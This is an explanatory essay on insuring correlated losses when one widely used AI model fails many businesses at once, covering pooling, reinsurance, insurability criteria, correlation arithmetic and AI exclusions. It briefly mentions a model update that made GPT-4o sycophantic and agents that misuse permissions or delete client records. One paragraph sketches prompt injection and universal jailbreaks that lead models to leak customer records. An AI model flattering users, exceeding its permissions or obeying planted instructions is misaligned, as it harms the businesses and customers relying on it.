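# Insuring correlated failures of widely deployed AI models

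## How insurance spreads losses, and how one AI model can fail many users at once

Businesses in most industries now run part of their work on a few large AI models, which they rent from the companies that built them. A common-mode failure is a single fault in a shared model that causes losses for many users at about the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault at any one of these companies could therefore reach thousands of insured businesses. Insurance is the usual protection against rare, large losses, but it works best when customers' losses are unrelated.

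### Pooling, capital and reinsurance

An insurer collects a premium, a price that each policyholder pays in advance, from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. Nobody can say whether thieves will take a particular car this year. The total across many cars is much easier to predict. HMRC's *Economic basis of insurance*, a page from the British tax authority's manual, supposes that thieves steal one car in ten each year and that the thefts are independent. An insurer of ten cars expects one theft, but has about a one-in-four chance of two or more, which would at least double its bill. An insurer of 100,000 cars expects 10,000 thefts, and the total will stray from that figure by more than 200 in only about 3.5% of years. (The manual puts it at about 1%, which is a little low, but the lesson survives.)

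If an insurer sells *n* policies, each with an independent chance *p* of a loss *L*, the expected total loss is *npL* and its standard deviation is *L*√(*np*(1−*p*)). Premium income grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*n*. If each car has a 10% chance of a loss, the standard deviation falls from 95% of the expected total for ten cars to just under 1% for 100,000.

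Bad years still happen, so insurers hold reserves to pay the claims they expect and capital from shareholders to pay the claims they don't. Kousky (2018) explains that insurers manage their capital to keep the chance of insolvency below a set level, which European Union rules put at 0.5% a year, or one year in 200. Shareholders want a return on that capital, and premiums have to supply it. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) points out that two sets of policies with similar expected payouts can need very different amounts of capital if the losses in one are strongly correlated. *Explaining the Failure to Insure Catastrophic Risks* (2012) shows that when losses tend to occur together, an insurer may have to charge many times the expected loss to stay solvent.

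The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under one policy, and the retention is the part of the loss the policyholder bears first. Neither restricts how many policies pay out at once, so 10,000 policies with low limits can still add up to a very large loss for the insurer. Insurers call the total they would owe across all their policies from a single event their accumulation.

Insurers reduce their own risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Property and Casualty Insurers Manage Risk?* (2015) gives two examples. An insurer that will risk no more than $100 million on one customer can still sell a $500 million policy if four reinsurers take $100 million each. A Californian fire insurer can pay the first $10 million of losses from a bad wildfire season itself, while five reinsurers each cover the next $20 million in turn, up to a total of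 $110 million. If a reinsurer defaults, the original insurer still owes its customers the money.

Insurers buy much more reinsurance when their losses tend to come together. In 2013, according to the Chicago Fed, American insurers passed on 4.3% of their car premiums and 39.5% of their aircraft premiums to reinsurers. Travelers, which insured people and companies in every state, passed on 7.7% of all its premiums, while Florida Peninsula Holdings, which insured almost nothing but Florida homes, passed on 58%. Reinsurers can cover Florida's hurricanes because they also cover risks that Florida's weather does not affect. Unrelated risks are harder to find among AI policies, since a dentist in Ohio and a shipping line in Rotterdam may use the same model. A reinsurer would have to balance AI policies against other kinds of risk, such as earthquakes and storms.

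### Losses to the deployer, and claims against it

A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model in its own products or operations. A model failure can cause it two kinds of financial loss. First-party losses fall directly on the deployer. *Cyber Insurance*, a guide for small businesses from the US Federal Trade Commission, includes lost income, data recovery and the cost of investigators among these. Third-party losses arise when someone else, such as a customer, is harmed and claims against the deployer, which then has to pay lawyers and perhaps damages.

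Several ordinary business policies might answer, depending on the loss:

| What happens | Kind of loss | Policy it may reach | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unavailable and sales stop | First-party | Cyber, under business interruption | A waiting period; wording on outside suppliers |
| An AI agent corrupts the deployer's records | First-party | Cyber, under data recovery | Wording on the cause, and on who held the data |
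| A client loses money on defective software or output | Third-party | Technology errors and omissions | Exclusions for AI output |
| Rejected job applicants allege bias in a hiring tool | Third-party | Employment practices liability | Broad AI exclusions |
| Someone suffers injury or property damage | Third-party | Commercial general liability | The standard generative-AI exclusion of January 2026 |
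| Shareholders sue over statements about AI | Third-party | Directors and officers | Broad AI exclusions |

Most of these pairings follow Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders. It stresses that which policy responds usually depends far more on how the claimant frames the claim than on the technology. A business that lets its staff use a vendor's tool faces the same problem as one that builds AI products.

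Insurers designed none of these policies with AI in mind, as Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* observes. Many neither include nor exclude AI losses, and the protection they may give is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent cover in March 2026. The rest was under affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses.

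Coverage for even a plain outage can depend on a policy's wording. Cyber policies tend to concern systems that the policyholder runs, so a failure at an outside provider may need specific language, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Claims After AWS Outage Won’t be a One-Size-Fits-All Solution* (2025). Waiting periods commonly run from six to twelve hours. The Amazon cloud outage that prompted the article reportedly lasted up to 18 hours, so a customer with a twelve-hour waiting period could claim for at most six hours of loss. Chubb, a large insurer, advises buyers to check whether their policy treats a vendor's failure as "outsourced provider risk".

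*One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that names four AI loss scenarios, including a defective output and an outage at a critical AI provider. Each scenario involves different policies, but the report does not specify which. An insurer that counts only its cyber policies could badly underestimate its exposure to a single event, because the same event may also produce claims under its liability policies.

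### From developer to reinsurer

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, rent them to deployers, sometimes through a software platform. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, an article by the law firm SDV, notes that a lawsuit over an AI error may name the developer, the platform, the deployer and the end user, each with its own insurance.

In practice, much of the cost falls on the deployer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how developers' contracts cap what they will pay when their models fail, leaving the rest of the risk with their business customers. The deployer passes part of that risk to its insurer, and the insurer passes part to reinsurers. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. But it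 takes over only the rights its customer had, so a cap that binds the deployer will usually bind the insurer too.

Each step from deployer to insurer to reinsurer brings together more users of the same model. A deployer knows which model it rents, but CSIS reports that its insurer often does not, and cannot see what the model does in the deployer's business. A reinsurer is even further removed from deployers because it covers many insurers, whose customers may all depend on one developer.

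### Four kinds of common-mode failure

In an outage, the model or the cloud service it runs on stops responding. A travel company whose booking agent runs on the model loses a day's sales, and so do competitors that use the same model. These losses are mostly first-party, start at a known hour and end when service returns. By Trout and colleagues' count, three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, so even deployers with different models can have outages at the same time.

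A developer can release an update that makes a model worse at some task. For example, if the new version misreads renewal dates in contracts, thousands of firms could miss deadlines, and clients who lose money could sue. Because the model keeps running, losses can build up for weeks before anyone connects them. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. CyberCube, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers, warns that AI can cause harm through flawed output even when it works exactly as designed. A mild case occurred in 2025, when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found it sycophantic.

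A criminal might find a sentence that, hidden in a web page or an email, makes an AI model send customer records to a stranger. Because copies of a model share their weaknesses, the same attack can work on every copy, whereas a trick that fools one human clerk may not fool the next. Trout and colleagues list several attacks of this kind, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards wherever it runs) and hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent. As of July 2026, they knew of demonstrations but no major losses.

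A developer may retire a model, or a government may force it off the market. A lender whose credit tool passed its checks on that model would then have to rebuild the tool on another model and test it again, and may have to stop lending in the meantime. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists such regulatory action among the upstream events that would hit every business using the model at once. The Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to CSIS. Insurers may doubt that a withdrawal counts as an accident, because it is a deliberate decision.

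Most companies that build applications keep a backup ready with a second provider, according to Trout and colleagues, and each provider runs several families of models that tend to fail in different ways. A backup should help a good deal if the main provider has an outage or withdraws a model. It helps much less if a model version has a fault that nobody has noticed, and hardly at all if the same attack also works on the second provider's models.

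### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, one model serves 10,000 deployers, all fully insured. Each year there is a 1% chance of a failure that costs every deployer $2 million, or $20 billion in all. The losses all fall in the same year.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives the expected yearly cost of such an event as its yearly probability times the number of customers times the average loss. Here that comes to $200 million, or $20,000 for each deployer. If expected cost were all that mattered, a premium somewhat above $20,000 would be enough.

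If 10,000 deployers each faced an independent 1% annual risk of a $2 million loss, the expected annual loss would still be $200 million. About 100 deployers would suffer a loss in a typical year, and the worst year in 200 would cost insurers only about $255 million. With the shared model, insurers pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $20 billion in the other. To survive the worst year in 200, they need access to nearly 80 times as much money, even though average claims are the same. Adding another 10,000 deployers on the same model would double the possible loss to $40 billion without changing its probability.

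If the chance of failure were 0.4% instead of 1%, an insurer that looked only at the solvency standard's cutoff of one year in 200 (0.5%) would not need to hold any capital against the event. Another actuarial measure, the average of losses beyond the cutoff, would still be $16 billion.

The assumptions are crude. A real failure would spare some users and hurt others far more, and exclusions and policy limits would leave part of the loss with the deployers. No loss record supports the 1% figure. The insurance industry could also absorb a loss of this size. The Chicago Fed reports that private insurers covered $41.1 billion of property and homeowners' claims after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and that very few insurers faced insolvency that year.

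The first question is whether private capital can carry this kind of risk at a premium deployers would pay. If it cannot, the second is what a public scheme should look like. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* would leave ordinary harms to private insurers and put shocks to a whole model in a public or pooled layer. That leaves open who would pay for the layer. A government could promise to pay part of the losses above a set level, as the United States does for terrorism, set up a programme modelled on plans for pandemic insurance, or make developers fund the cover, as nuclear operators do.

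## The case that private insurers cannot cover such a failure

Insurers usually use nine criteria to judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published them in 1982. Five concern the losses, which should happen by chance, be moderate on average, and be frequent enough to estimate. The largest loss should be one that insurers can survive, and customers should not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Two criteria concern the market. Premiums have to cover the insurer's costs and still be affordable, and policy limits have to be high enough to make the cover worth buying. The last two are that the cover should be lawful and consistent with public policy.

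### Generative AI against Berliner's criteria

The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, applied these criteria to generative AI in its October 2025 report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The report draws on a 22-question online survey, conducted in February 2025, of 600 people who decide or influence what insurance their organisation buys, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. All of them worked for organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years.

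More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution, which is sensible because respondents did not have to pay the premium. Demand was strongest among frequent users of AI and among firms that had already suffered severe failures. This pattern, called adverse selection, worries insurers because the customers most eager to buy may also be the most likely to claim.

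So the obstacle is not a lack of demand. Jia and colleagues assessed supply separately, rating whether generative AI poses minimal challenges to each criterion, poses some challenges or violates it. These ratings reflect their own judgement, which they call inherently subjective, rather than the survey. In a shorter summary, they single out three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS counts three violations, five criteria with some challenges and one with minimal challenges. Its main discussion names the same three violations, but its list of key judgments wrongly replaces average loss with loss frequency.

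The assessment covers every kind of generative AI risk, from copyright claims to deepfake fraud. A common-mode failure does better on some criteria and worse on others:

| Criterion | Generative AI in general, according to Jia and colleagues | A common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Hard to judge without systematic testing of outputs | Largely met for outages and hidden defects; doubtful for a deliberate withdrawal |
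| Maximum possible loss | Violated: faulty code or a long-lasting error could cause huge losses | Violated for any one insurer with many customers on the model |
| Average loss | Violated: misinformation or fines can be very costly | Perhaps moderate for each deployer, but enormous for the whole event |
| Loss frequency | Hard to estimate now; enough losses likely in the medium term | Very hard to estimate, and likely to stay so |
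| Information asymmetry | Violated: insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI | Serious, mainly because insurers often don't know who uses which model |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may not afford | Doubtful, because of the capital that insurers would need |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | Low limits are likely |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | Few objections to compensating a business for its supplier's fault |
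| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | Little difficulty for a deployer's own losses; more for claims against it |

Loss frequency is the biggest difference. As businesses use more AI, insurers will see more claims over chatbot errors and learn what a typical one costs. But they will learn very little from those claims about the chance that a whole model fails, just as they can learn little about earthquakes from records of kitchen fires.

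Average loss is less clear. CSIS supports the poor rating with losses ranging from C$812 for an Air Canada chatbot's mistake to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It attributes both to AI confidently generating false content, but these are different risks, and an insurer would price them separately. If a model went down for a day, losses at similar deployers might be fairly similar and quite modest, and the problem would be the number of losses.

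Insurers may still cover a risk that scores poorly on Berliner's criteria. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) applied the criteria to cyber risk using 994 recorded losses, and found that losses were highly interrelated, there was too little data and information asymmetries were severe. Insurers now sell cyber policies widely, although CSIS estimates that the market took roughly 20 years to mature. Jia and colleagues believe that insurers can cover generative AI risks with new products and better models, and urge them to start with pilots. Their assessment is good evidence that cover will be limited and expensive for some time, but they did not separately assess the losses that many deployers would suffer together.

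### Independence as a separate test

Correlation affects several of Berliner's nine criteria, especially the maximum possible loss, but none of them requires losses to be independent. Leung and colleagues condense Berliner's list into six criteria, one of which is independence. The others are randomness, assessable probability and severity, a bounded maximum loss, an economically feasible premium, and the absence of intentional acts and moral hazard. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

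One study compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which makes 1,430 pairs. Three coders independently judged from marketing pages, filings and press reports whether each product expressly covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no public position. They found express cover in 243 pairs, exclusions in 91 and unclear positions in 127. The remaining 969 had no public position or did not apply. Given these sources, the figures describe what insurers say they cover and may overstate what they would pay.

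One of the 55 threats is foundation-model concentration, the dependence of many businesses on a few large AI models. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered the combined losses of many policyholders from one model's failure. It was unclear whether three products, including standard cyber insurance, would cover an individual deployer's claim.

Hallucination, when a model presents something false as fact, meets all six of their criteria:

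| Criterion | Hallucination | Foundation-model concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Met | Met |
| Ability to assess probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Independent losses | Met | Violated |
| Bounded maximum loss | Met | Violated |
| Economically feasible premium | Met | Violated |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | Met | Met |

Concentration meets the last criterion because a deployer with insurance may be careless about its own backups but cannot make the developer's model more likely to fail. Insurers can only partly assess the probability of failure because developers publish records of past incidents, but serious incidents are rare.

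The three violations are closely connected. If one fault can affect every deployer, the total loss can be very large, so insurers need a great deal of capital and premiums rise. Counting these as three separate objections makes the case look broader than it is. Leung and colleagues also overstate the maximum loss when they describe it as unbounded in the limit. Policy limits cap what insurers owe, so 10,000 policies with limits of $2 million cannot cost more than $20 billion, excluding any legal costs payable on top. But silent cover makes even that calculation difficult, because an insurer may not know which of its other policies it will have to pay out on.

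Spreading policies across industries and countries protects insurers less than usual from AI model failures. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns flaws in widely used models could cause correlated losses across both.

### What correlation does to the premium

Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies and the loss on each has variance σ², the square of its standard deviation. Any two losses have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the total loss is the sum of *n* individual variances, each equal to σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the links between policies, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

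σ²/*n* + ρσ²(*n* − 1)/*n*

As the insurer sells more policies, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ². Rearranging the formula as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n* shows that the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². This minimum is zero when losses are independent, but any positive correlation leaves some risk that the insurer cannot remove by selling more policies.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million. The standard deviation for one deployer is about $199,000. The expected total is $200 million whatever the correlation, but its standard deviation varies enormously:

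| Correlation between deployers' losses | Expected total loss | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent losses) | $200 million | About $20 million |
| 0.01 | $200 million | About $200 million |
| 0.1 | $200 million | About $630 million |
| 1 (one common failure) | $200 million | About $2 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between deployers' losses matters a lot. It would arise if about 1% of each deployer's expected loss came from a failure that hit everyone and the rest came from unrelated accidents. With 10,000 customers, the standard deviation of the total loss would then be ten times what it is with independent losses. Growing to 100,000 customers would reduce the standard deviation of the average loss per customer only from about $20,000 to $19,900, compared with a drop from about $2,000 to $630 if losses were independent.

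If one common failure affects every deployer, insurers need $20 billion to pay all the claims. If shareholders want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $1.6 billion a year. Adding the expected loss of $200 million brings the premium to $1.8 billion, nine times the expected loss. Each deployer would pay $180,000 a year for $2 million of cover. If losses were independent, insurers would need only about $55 million beyond the expected claims to cover claims in the worst year in 200, and each deployer would pay about $20,440 a year.

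At $180,000 a year, insurance offers the deployer almost no advantage. The deployer could set aside $2 million of its own and, at the same 8%, bear the same yearly cost, including its expected loss. Insurance normally saves money because customers share a pool of capital much smaller than the sum of their possible losses, but they can't share it when they all claim at once.

If insurers hold capital equal to the whole loss, the ratio of premium to expected loss is 1 + *r*/*p*, where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *p* is the yearly probability of the failure. With an 8% cost of capital, the premium would be 2.6 times the expected loss for a failure expected once in 20 years, and 81 times for one expected once in 1,000 years. Insurance is therefore the worst value for the rarest failures, even though businesses most need help with those.

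Few deployers would pay such prices. In their survey, Jia and colleagues asked about increases relative to existing insurance costs. A firm willing to pay 20% more would pay the $180,000 premium only if it already spent at least $900,000 a year on insurance. Leung and colleagues conclude that a premium reflecting the full correlated loss would exceed any plausible willingness to pay, though they estimate neither figure.

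The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The 8% should be the return shareholders want above the interest their capital earns. If 8% is the total return they want and safe bonds provide half of it, the premium falls to five times the expected loss. Insurers would also need less capital for a failure that affected only some deployers. The most important assumption is that the $20 billion backs no other risks. Supporters of private cover reply that insurers can use the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, which would make the cover much cheaper.

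### Hidden use, growing exposure and falling investments

An insurer can't set aside the right amount of capital if it doesn't know how many of its customers depend on the same model. Say it has 1,000 customers that use AI, each with a $2 million limit. One failure could cost it $600 million if 300 of them use the same model, or $1.6 billion if 800 do. Customers themselves may not know which model they use, since it may be inside software they bought from someone else.

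CSIS describes a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association of 144 participants in Lloyd's of London, a large marketplace for insuring unusual risks. They answered mostly from opinion rather than data. The association found that insurers collected little information on AI use when they sold policies and often could not tell whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business.

Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine explains in the Geneva Association's report that insurers can often evaluate a customer's cybersecurity from public information, whereas AI mostly sits inside the company and is harder to assess. A customer can also change its model or give it new work after buying the policy. Jia and colleagues suggest audits, certificates and reporting duties as remedies. These would help most with ordinary AI errors, where a careful deployer is safer than a careless one. To measure exposure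 to a common-mode failure, an insurer mainly needs to know which models each customer uses and what would stop if one failed. This requires much less than a full audit, so part of this objection may be temporary.

Exposure is also growing. Jia and colleagues cite McKinsey surveys in which the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. CSIS reports that 86% of underwriters at Lloyd's, who decide which risks to accept, expected their customers to use more AI over the following two to three years. The possible loss grows with the number of users, so an insurer's estimate may be too low by the time the policy expires. Exposure can keep growing even after the share of firms using AI levels off, because those firms can give it more important work.

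A further argument is that an AI failure serious enough to cause claims at thousands of companies could also reduce the value of those companies' shares and bonds. Insurers invest part of their premiums and capital in such assets, and expect to sell some of their investments after a disaster. Reinsurance News quotes Kevin Kalinich, who works on emerging risks at the insurance broker Aon, warning that systemic AI disruption could combine capital-market volatility with "cascading liability claims".

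If the failure in the example also cut the value of insurers' investments by 10%, they would need to start with about $22.2 billion to have $20 billion left for claims. At an 8% cost of capital, that would raise the premium from nine to nearly ten times the expected loss. This increase is small compared with the effect of correlated claims, and an insurer with mostly government bonds might avoid it. A day's outage would probably have little effect on markets. The argument about investment losses is stronger if a government withdraws a widely used model, or if a serious defect makes investors doubt the companies that depend on it.

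### What insurers are excluding

The best-known version of the main objection also comes from Kalinich. He told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. CSIS quotes him as saying that they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses", which he calls a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

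The second case is worse because insurers can't readily tell how large the total might become. The number of claims can't be the whole problem, since 1,000 losses of $400,000 would also come to $400 million. Kalinich nevertheless argued in *Guardrails and Growth* (2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, that insurance has a pivotal role in responsible AI adoption because it encourages businesses to change their behaviour and meet standards.

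Insurers' policies are evidence of what they believe. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability policies protect a business when others claim against it for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three exclusions. For harm arising out of generative AI, one removes all of these kinds of cover, another removes only the part that includes libel, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from a business's products and completed work.

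In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) notes that ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. He says insurers are concerned because AI can turn an isolated error into a systemic one. In his example, a badly adjusted AI vision system passes a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. The example involves only one manufacturer, but a fault in a shared model could cause the same problem at many manufacturers.

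The ISO forms are weaker evidence about common-mode failures than they seem. A deployer that loses sales during an outage would normally claim on its cyber policy, which these forms don't change. The forms matter more if a shared defect injures people or damages property.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI played a part. Counting only threats that the public wording clearly captured, Leung and colleagues found that ISO's forms excluded three of their 55 threats and one Berkley form excluded 39. The Berkley form applies to directors' liability and to errors and omissions policies, where many AI claims would otherwise arise.

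State regulators have mostly allowed insurers to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by *The Information*, a technology news site, that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to do so. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Insurers that receive approval may not use the exclusions. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* and other reports on the filings, AIG, one of the largest insurers, told regulators that it had no plans to introduce its exclusion but wanted the option because it expected AI claims to increase. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed said that it might not be known how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

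AI agents, which can act as well as produce text, make the wording harder to apply. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports doubts over whether existing policies cover business disruption caused by an agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it. Berkley's wording would plainly exclude a claim over an agent that deleted a client's records. Under ISO's definition, the parties might dispute whether the loss arose from content the AI created or from an action it took, and an insurer could reply that the agent's command was itself code. Such disputes give insurers a reason to write exclusions specifically for agents.

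Insurers may exclude AI for reasons other than correlation, such as having too little data to set a price or wanting to sell AI cover separately. Lyons points out that insurers responded to hacking losses about 20 years ago by adding many exclusions, while the market for dedicated cyber policies boomed. Insurers have also had few AI claims so far. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described claim activity as "very limited" and wanted to understand better how AI risks accumulate. Marsh opposes broad exclusions, and as a broker it has an interest in keeping cover available.

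According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb agreed to cover some AI-related incidents but excluded events that could affect many customers at once. It would have little reason to make that distinction if its only concern were a lack of data or a general dislike of AI. Leung and colleagues expect more insurers to exclude failures at AI providers, or to set a separate, lower limit on what they will pay for them. They say it would count against their view if a major provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market.

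## The case that private insurers and investors can cover it

There are two arguments for private cover. The first is that insurers have adapted to new risks before and will adapt to AI as they gain experience. The second is that, although one model failure could bring claims from thousands of deployers at once, the industry can pay for it as it pays for hurricanes, by capping each policy and sharing the total with investors around the world who also back unrelated risks. The first argument explains why companies already sell AI insurance, but cover for correlated failures depends mostly on the second.

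### The argument that the market will adapt

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover some AI claims without mentioning AI. Cover that explicitly includes AI exists only in "tiny bits", but cyber insurance began that way too. They also want AI liability analysed by category, because a problem with insuring injuries and property damage need not affect insuring other kinds of liability.

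An insurer that can't price injuries caused by a warehouse robot may still be able to price libel by a chatbot, so it makes little sense to call AI as a whole insurable or uninsurable. But assessing each risk separately also shows that dependence on a few models is harder to insure. Leung and colleagues found that it failed three of their six criteria, while hallucination met all six.

Silent cover is less certain protection because insurers are now adding exclusions, though they may do so slowly. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that a softening market, in which insurers compete harder for customers, makes them reluctant to exclude AI. That reluctance helps deployers for now, but it leaves insurers exposed to correlated claims they never priced.

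Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. Leung and colleagues recount that after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, Lloyd's required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. Fenwick sees AI following a similar path from silent cover, where policies neither include nor exclude a risk, to exclusions and dedicated products. Insurance Insider expects AI risk to be harder to separate from other risks. A cyber intrusion is a recognisable event, whereas AI may be one of several tools a business was using when something went wrong.

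Cyber insurance is now a large market, though probably not quite as large as Abraham and Sharkey suggest. They put it at $16.6 billion in the United States alone, while Trout and colleagues put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion. Less encouragingly, Trout and colleagues also report that businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses from the average breach, and that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Insurers pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers.

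Cyber insurers have dealt with correlated losses largely by refusing to cover them in full. Trout and colleagues list exclusions for attacks by nation states, "war-like acts" and failures of critical infrastructure, along with lower limits for catastrophes. Cyber insurance shows that a market can grow from almost nothing to billions of dollars in premiums, but it is a poor precedent for full cover against a failure that hits everyone.

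Abraham and Sharkey's argument concerns liability, so it does not apply to the sales that deployers lose during an outage. It does apply when customers sue over a shared defect, but only to each lawsuit on its own. An insurer that can pay one client whose contract the model misread can't necessarily pay 10,000 such clients in the same year. Liability insurers have faced correlated losses before. Trout and colleagues note that the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed legal doctrine in ways insurers had not predicted. The market recovered, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's long-run optimism, but a deployer needs cover in the year of the failure.

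### The AI policies now on sale

Leung and colleagues count 14 affirmative AI products. Managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies using other insurers' capital, dominate the market. Five of the best-known sellers are:

| Seller | What it covers | Highest published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Set separately for each guarantee |
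| Armilla (since April 2025) | Liability for model errors and failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| AIUC (since July 2025) | Hallucinations, copyright claims and data leaks involving AI agents | $50 million |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | AI liability of mid-sized companies | About $9.25 million |
| CFC | AI wording added to professional, technology and cyber policies | Depends on the policy |

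Armilla (2026) announced its $25 million limit in January, as other insurers were restricting AI cover. The Testudo figure is less certain because it comes from AgentInsured, an anonymous website about the market. CFC adds AI cover to policies that businesses already buy (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

Munich Re's product, unlike the others, backs the performance guarantees that companies give when they sell AI tools. A company might guarantee that its tool will read 95% of invoices correctly. If the tool falls short, Munich Re covers what the company owes its customers. One bad update to a shared model could push many guaranteed tools below their promised level together. Leung and colleagues point out that Munich Re charges by volume, caps each guarantee and receives regular reports, which could reveal a cluster of failures early. The caps limit the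 total payout, but the reports help only after performance has begun to fall.

Some of the policies are broad. Leung and colleagues found that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publicly claims to cover 44 of the 55 threats they considered, compared with 30 for Armilla, 22 for Testudo and 12 for Munich Re. But they found it unclear whether three of the products, including AIUC's, cover the failure of a shared model.

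Cover also does not necessarily grow where losses are most common. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records may miss drift because slow declines often go unreported. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that insurers will supply the cover businesses most need.

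The newest policies at least make clear which insurer pays. Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, launched a joint arrangement with Armilla in 2026. Chaucer's cyber policy is the first to cover outages and lost business, with a $10 million limit. A separate Armilla policy covers wrong outputs and harmful actions by AI agents when no cyber event has occurred. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends combining policies in this way, with rules for allocating losses and separate limits for AI.

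Such rules prevent a deployer from being left without cover because each insurer expects the other to pay. They do less to reduce accumulation, because the same capital may back both policies. Chaucer, for example, sells the cyber policy and is one of the insurers that Armilla names as backing its AI policy. The limits look modest for a single customer, but if 800 deployers using the same model each had $25 million of cover for its failure, insurers could owe $20 billion.

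### Spreading one failure across unrelated risks

A hurricane also produces thousands of claims in the same week, yet very few private insurers became insolvent after Katrina. Insurers could treat an AI model much as they treat a stretch of coast, as a risk shared by many policies.

An insurer would begin with a sublimit, a lower limit inside a policy for one kind of loss. A deployer might have $2 million of cover for its own AI mistakes but only $200,000 for a failure at the company that supplies its model. With 10,000 such policies, insurers could owe at most $2 billion for one failure. This cap holds only if the deployers' other policies contain similar wording. Otherwise, insurers could have to pay the rest of the loss under liability policies that don't mention AI.

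Alternatively, the insurer could exclude provider failures from its standard policy and sell that cover separately for an extra premium. It would then know which customers had bought the cover and could ask each one which model it used. Munich Re's head of AI insurance, whom Trout and colleagues cite, expects exclusions to create this "repurchase demand". The deployers with the weakest backups would be the most eager to buy, so the insurer would also have to ask about backups.

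To apply an exclusion, someone must also establish where a fault began. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster could rerun the customer's prompts on the model without the deployer's software. If the error recurs, the fault is probably in the model. But the test requires logs that many deployers may not keep, and the developer may have changed the model by then.

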